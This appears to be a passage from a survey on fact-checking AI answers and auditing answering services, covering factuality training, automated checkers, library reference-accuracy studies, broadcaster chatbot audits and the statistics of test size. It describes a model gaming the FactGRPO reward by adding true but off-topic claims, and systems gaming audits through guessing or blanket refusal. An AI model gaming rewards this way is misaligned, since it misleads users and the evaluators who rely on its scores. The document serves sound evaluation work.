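The answers in this evaluation averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. The average rewrite therefore fixed about 1.6 errors and failed to preserve 1.2 correct claims. It may have left out some of those correct claims rather than made them false, but a reader could still miss useful information. The original answers to a set of history questions were already about 89% accurate, and correcting them brought almost no gain. It makes sense to correct only the sentences that fail a check and to show the reader what changed.

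### Training models to be factual

Checking answers would take less work if models wrote accurate ones in the first place. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods that train models to be more factual and could not fully reproduce the published results of any. They then trained the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with each method, and none made it substantially more factual. They used less training than the original researchers, in one case a tenth as much, so the methods may work better with the full amount.

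The training rewards partly explain these problems. FactGRPO gives a model S/(1 + T) points for factual precision, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 8/11, or 0.73. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims, it gets 18/21, or 0.86. A separate relevance term contributed too little to prevent this, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained supported but off-topic claims. FAITH, which rewards short correct answers, produced replies of about one sentence when people would want a full biography.

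These rewards also don't depend on who published the evidence, so a model could earn the full reward for accurately repeating minimumwage.com. Training a model to judge sources would require questions on which a reputable source and a poor one disagree, like those Ge and colleagues collected, and a reward for relying on the source that suits the question.

### Objections to automatic checking

The most serious worry is that a checker will repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer, even if the two come from different companies. A checker that relies on memory can also make an answer worse. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues asked models to correct 100 claims that were already true. When the models used only their own knowledge, they kept the meaning of 17% to 30% of the claims, depending on the model. FactCorrector, which retrieves evidence, kept 60% to 87%. New evidence therefore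 matters more than consulting a second model, but it does not prevent every mistake, since Zhu and colleagues' checking agent could find the same false documents as the model it was checking.

Every reliability rating also depends on somebody's judgement. Media Bias/Fact Check, an American site with volunteer writers, had reports on 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's test with people, and nine of those were incomplete. Asking the public instead would not remove the problem. Ge and colleagues' annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that the site had flagged as unreliable. A generated background check has the same weakness, because it relies on web pages that may need background checks of their own. Schlichtkrull calls this "turtles all the way down" and concludes that such a report can help only people who already trust some sources. The report can at least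 show its reasons and links, so a reader who disagrees with a rating can see the basis for it.

Human checking is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid three professional annotators about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average answer. Programs are cheaper, but their costs also grow with the length of the answer. FactCorrector compares every claim with every page it retrieves, so an answer with 12 claims and 60 retrieved pages needs 720 calls to a model. Few services would pay for that to check an answer about opening hours. A service could run a full check only on medical, legal or financial answers, or when the user requests one. Every check could start with the claims that answer the question.

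A "verified" badge might also stop people from checking for themselves. The studies of background checks and claim checkers did not test this, but there are reasons to expect it. People who saw only a model's explanation missed more errors, and Caulfield dropped the fact-checker's verdict from his prompt because it distracted people. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, some participants without a background check went online and found the information themselves. People given a background check may be less likely to search, and would then miss whatever it left out.

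A badge would also suggest more reliability than current checkers have, since the best systems in Zheng and colleagues' test accepted over a third of the unsupported claims. A safer design would mark the claims that failed and show the supporting passage next to those that passed. A reader could then confirm an important claim in a few seconds without trusting the checker.

The table sets out the parts of the work that programs can do, and what they leave to people.

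| Practice | Component | Evidence so far | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the question | Clarifying question before the search | Models seldom ask one | Explain what the answer is for |
| Split the answer into claims | Claim extractor | One of 410 extracted claims misstated the answer | Choose the claims that matter |
| Search without assuming the answer | Several neutral queries, with a separate judge | A wrong hint cost some models over 40 points in Xiao and Yu's test | Avoid suggesting the answer |
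| Investigate the publisher | Background check, filter or ranking weight | Deciding whom to trust felt easier, but effects on people's accuracy are unknown | Decide whether the source suits the question |
| Check for support | Claim checker | Systems that search accepted 36% to 66% of unsupported claims in Zheng and colleagues' test | Read the passages behind important claims |
| Trace to the original | Prompt for primary sources, then a search | Little beyond Caulfield's own trials, which went poorly for old photographs | Find out who observed or recorded the event |
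| Revise or withdraw | Correcting model | Fixed 67% of wrong claims but failed to preserve 28% of correct ones | Compare the old and new versions |
| Prompt the reader to investigate | ReadProbe, DRAGUN reports, browser information | A small pilot of ReadProbe | Read the evidence and reach a verdict |

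## Auditing an answering service with test questions

Anyone who runs or chooses an answering service needs to know how often it is right, and checking a single answer doesn't show that. Since the 1960s, library researchers have tried to measure it by unobtrusive testing, in which a person known as a proxy poses as an ordinary user, asks library staff questions with known answers, and records what happens. An AI system can be tested in much the same way, though librarians' long argument over their own scores shows how easy it is to misread the results.

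### The 55 percent rule

Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published the best-known test in 1986. They sent graduate students to 26 American libraries with collections of government publications, according to Tewell (2010) in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*. The students asked 15 questions at each library, 390 in all. Each question was about a fact or the details of a publication, and all could be answered from government documents. The staff answered 241 correctly, or 62%. Specialists in government documents answered 65% correctly, and general reference librarians 59%.

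The famous 55% figure is a generalisation from this test and earlier ones, whose results were mostly between 50% and 62%. Hernon and McClure asked whether reference desks still deserved so much of a library's staff and money. According to an account Tewell quotes, librarians reacted "first with shock, then with denial".

Whitlatch's *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* lists the failures as 96 wrong answers (about a quarter of all the questions), 30 "don't know" replies without a referral, and 23 cases in which staff wrongly said the library had no suitable source. Staff rarely spent more than five minutes on a question.

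### How the questions set the score

Andrew Hubbertz, a retired Canadian librarian, thinks the 55% figure mostly reflects how researchers write their tests. In *The Fallacy in the 55 Percent Rule* (Hubbertz, 2007), he compares an unobtrusive test to a school exam. Researchers want to tell good libraries from bad ones, so they avoid questions that every library or no library would get right. Terence Crowley, who pioneered the method, tried out his questions first and rejected any that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of libraries answered correctly. Questions chosen this way will produce an average score near the middle of the scale.

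Hubbertz demonstrated this with McClure and Hernon's earlier 20-question test. He recalculated the scores using only the ten questions libraries had found easiest, and then only the ten hardest.

| Questions counted | All libraries | Northeast | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 37% | 49% | 20% |
| Ten easiest | 52% | 66% | 33% |
| Ten hardest | 22% | 32% | 8% |

Northeastern libraries do better on every version of the test, so it is a reasonable way to rank the two regions. But the overall score more than doubles with easier questions, so it can't measure how good library service is in general.

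Results from other researchers' tests vary even more. In *Whatever happened to "Always Cite the Source?"*, Agosto and Anderton phoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five easy questions, such as the population of Montana. Library students had supplied the questions, which they had actually asked by phone. The staff answered 93.6% correctly. Agosto and Anderton contrast this with a Canadian test that used hard questions, such as whether it was legal to sell a particular petrol additive, where 34.2% of the answers were correct.

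Suppose a library's staff would get 93.6% of easy questions and 34.2% of hard ones right. If 80% of the test questions are easy, the staff would score 0.8 × 93.6 + 0.2 × 34.2, or about 82%. If only 35% are easy, the same staff would score about 55%.

Neither kind of question is typical at a university library. Whitlatch found that only 11% of 257 enquiries at five academic libraries in California were for a specific fact, while 71% were requests for material on a subject or for help using a source. The librarians rated the factual questions as less familiar. The unobtrusive tests had therefore focused on a small part of the job, and perhaps one of the harder parts.

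Scores are higher when researchers use real questions. *Peer review of chat reference transcripts* (Pomerantz, Luo and McClure, 2006) compares the 55% figure with Saxton and Richardson's study of genuine enquiries, which used a similar definition of a correct answer and found more than 90% correct. The librarians in that study knew about it, which could account for some of the gap. But Agosto and Anderton's librarians didn't know they were being tested and still scored above 90%, so easy questions alone can produce such a score.

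Stored chats let researchers study how staff normally answer real questions. In *Not Dead Yet!*, Radford and Connaway (2013) examined the simple factual questions in transcripts of library chats. Librarians answered 78% of them correctly, completely and with citations in 2004–2006, and 90% in 2010.

### Sources, referrals and willingness to return

A correct answer can still be poor service if the user has no way to check it. In Agosto and Anderton's test, librarians named no source in 68.8% of calls and gave enough detail to find the source in only 5.6%. Even when asked for the population of Montana, which few people know by heart, eight of the 25 librarians named no source.

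Whitlatch suggests judging librarians on whether they identify a proper source, because they can't be expected to assess accuracy in every subject. That standard is fair to a librarian who hands over a book, but too lenient for an AI answer, which may cite a suitable page and misreport it.

An audit also needs to score referrals separately. Agosto and Anderton describe a test in which a researcher named Paskoff phoned 51 health libraries with six factual questions. The libraries answered 63.4% correctly, referred 25.2% elsewhere, got 3.6% wrong and gave no answer to the rest. Their share of correct answers is almost the same as in Hernon and McClure's test, where about 25% of the answers were wrong. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones gives Paskoff's libraries a score of about 60 out of 100 and Hernon and McClure's about 37. Services with nearly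 the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in how often they give wrong answers, though the two tests used different questions, so the scores don't show that the health librarians were better.

Durrance preferred to ask whether the proxies would return to the same librarian, because she thought this avoided the limitations of accuracy as a measure. Jardine reports in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story* that between 60% and 64% said they would. When Jardine surveyed real users at the University at Albany, 99 out of 100 said yes. The librarians in her survey knew about it, and a student behind the reference desk handed out the forms. Of the four people who said their question had not been answered satisfactorily, three were still "very satisfied" with the librarian.

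People may also say one thing about returning and do another. Hurley (2021), in *Repeat Users of Chat Reference*, found an actual return rate of 28% at one university's chat service, but a person whose question is settled may have no reason to come back.

Willingness to return helps show whether a librarian made somebody feel unwelcome, but it is a weak measure for AI systems, which are usually polite whether or not they are right. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied but accepted more faulty recommendations.

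### Library questions put to chatbots

In early 2023, Lai gave ChatGPT 58 questions that people had emailed to a music library at McGill University (*How Well Does ChatGPT Handle Reference Inquiries?*). She scored each answer from 1 to 3 for completeness, accuracy and further assistance, such as referring the user to other help. ChatGPT's answers were fair overall but poor on accuracy.

One person wanted to confirm when a Beethoven piano concerto was first performed. ChatGPT described earlier private performances and, when asked for a source, quoted the notes to a recording that Lai could not find. She scored the answer 3 for completeness and 1 for accuracy. Both scores are reasonable, but averaging them would have made an invented answer look only mediocre.

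Another person wanted a Mozart recording that a friend had heard on the radio and connected with McGill. ChatGPT invented a student ensemble at McGill University. A librarian realised that the friend might have meant the clarinettist Anthony McGill and sent a link to a performance.

A tester can accidentally help the system, as Lai did with her first question. She reworded it twice, the second time telling ChatGPT to answer as a McGill librarian, and scored the last reply. An ordinary user might have stopped at the first reply, which was too general to be much use.

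Other tests have been smaller. *Beyond the Algorithm* reports one with 30 questions drawn at random from the log of Rider University's libraries. Librarians did markedly better than ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT did not know the local rules. In *Evaluating AI Language Models for Reference Services*, Bailey reports a later comparison of four chatbots on 28 of Rider's chat questions. Google's Gemini came first, followed by the free version of ChatGPT, the paid version and Microsoft's Copilot, but so small a sample is a risky basis for choosing between them. Wheatley and Hervieux (2024), in *Comparing generative artificial intelligence tools to voice assistants using reference interactions*, used 25 questions based on real ones and found the answers relevant but sometimes inaccurate or poorly referenced.

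All these systems are now old. A more recent study, *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (2026), compares chatbots with a medical information scientist on 45 questions. Language models wrote the questions, and each one specifies the patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. Real people often leave out such details, like the nurse who didn't mention the tonsils, so a chatbot that does well on these questions may not do as well on those a hospital library receives.

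Test questions can also show whether a service treats people differently. Tewell mentions a 2006 study that tested whether librarians' emailed replies depended on the ethnicity suggested by the user's message. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) describes a similar test of six models using invented library users, with encouraging results. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) extends the method to public libraries, where the models' answers averaged 296 to 369 words, compared with 165 to 222 for academic libraries. The difference probably comes from the questions rather than favouritism, because the public library questions asked for step-by-step help with tasks such as scanning a document. To detect unequal treatment, a tester has to keep the question the same and change only the person asking it.

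### The broadcasters' audits

Journalists have run much larger tests than librarians. In the first, published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them about the news. *AI Chatbots Unable to Accurately Summarise News, BBC Finds* (Price, 2025) reports that the BBC found "significant inaccuracies" and distortions.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then worked with the BBC to repeat the exercise on a larger scale. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages, and professional journalists judged the answers.

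The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Results had improved somewhat since the BBC's first round, but errors remained common.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the overall average of 45% means the other three averaged about 35%, or (4 × 45 − 76) / 3. The separate figures would have been more useful than the average to someone choosing an assistant in 2025. All four assistants have changed since, and the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

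The journalists were well qualified to spot a distorted news story, but their employers have a stake in the results. The BBC/EBU report also argues that publishers need more control over how AI assistants use their work. That stake doesn't make the judgements wrong, but it would be useful for people without one to grade a sample of the same answers.

The BBC/EBU toolkit is useful for planning another audit because it separates errors that a single quality score would combine. It has categories for invented links, stories credited to the wrong outlet, an overconfident tone, and answers that change too much with the wording of the question. It also counts refusing a legitimate news question as a fault.

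### How many questions a test needs

If a system gets 55 of 100 questions right, its true rate on questions of that kind could easily be ten points higher or lower. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Here that gives 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 45% to 65%.

Telling two systems apart takes many more questions. If each system gets its own random set, the number needed for each is

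n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For systems that are right 90% and 85% of the time:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

| True accuracy of the two systems | Questions for each system |
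|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 90% and 60% | about 30 |

A test the size of Rider's could therefore reliably detect only a very large gap, at least if graders marked each answer as either right or wrong.

Giving both systems the same questions helps, because only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong can separate them. If d is the share of such questions, the number needed to detect a five-point gap is roughly

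n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − 0.05²))² / 0.05²

If the systems differ on 10% of the questions, the test needs about 310 questions instead of 680. AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, so the reduction could be considerable.

These formulas assume that the answers are independent. Hernon and McClure's 390 answers would then give an interval of 57% to 67% around their 62%, but they came from only 15 questions, and if one library misses a question, others are more likely to miss it too. The formula used earlier for models that share errors, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives a rough correction. If the correlation r between libraries' results on the same question were 0.2, the 26 attempts at each question would count as about 4.3 independent ones. The whole test would then count as about 65 independent answers, and the interval would widen to between 50% and 74%.

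The same applies to asking an AI one question many times. Five runs of 100 questions produce 500 answers, but if the correlation between runs is 0.7, they give only about as much information as 130 independent answers. Spending the money on more questions gives a better estimate of overall accuracy. Repeated runs are useful for finding answers that change from one day to the next, although five may not be enough. Five runs would miss a mistake that appears in one run out of ten 59% of the time.

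### Planning an audit of AI answers

Suppose a county library wants to choose between two AI systems that would answer questions when the building is closed. A sound audit could go like this:

1. Draw several hundred questions at random from the library's own emails and chats. Remove personal details but keep the users' wording, including its gaps and mistakes.
2. Before seeing any AI answers, have librarians write down the correct answer to each question and what kind of source would settle it. Check anything that may have changed on the day of the test.
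3. Add a separate set of harder questions, which will help to rank the systems, and report its score separately. Only the random set shows how often the library's users would get a right answer.
4. Include some questions that have no good answer, such as a request for an article that doesn't exist.
5. Send the questions through ordinary accounts and don't publish them beforehand. A company that knew the questions could prepare its system for them, much as librarians may be more helpful when they know about a survey.
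6. Run the questions where an error could do harm at least ten times, on different days.
7. Hide the systems' names from the graders. Have them score the answer and its source separately, including whether the cited page supports the claim.

Unobtrusive testing of librarians raises an ethical problem because the people tested have not consented. Testing a company's chatbot is easier to justify because nobody is secretly observing an employee's work. The library still has to protect the people whose questions it uses.

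The library must also decide how to score refusals relative to wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and both refusals and wrong answers earn 0, guessing can raise a system's score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which beats the 0 for a refusal only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, answering is better than refusing when the system is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 4 points, the threshold is 80%. The library might use the lower penalty for questions about films and the higher one for questions about medicines.

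For the questions with no good answer, a system should earn the full point for declining and might earn extra for referring the user to somebody who could help. The graders should also count how often each system declines a question that the librarians could answer. Otherwise a system could avoid every penalty by referring every question to a librarian.
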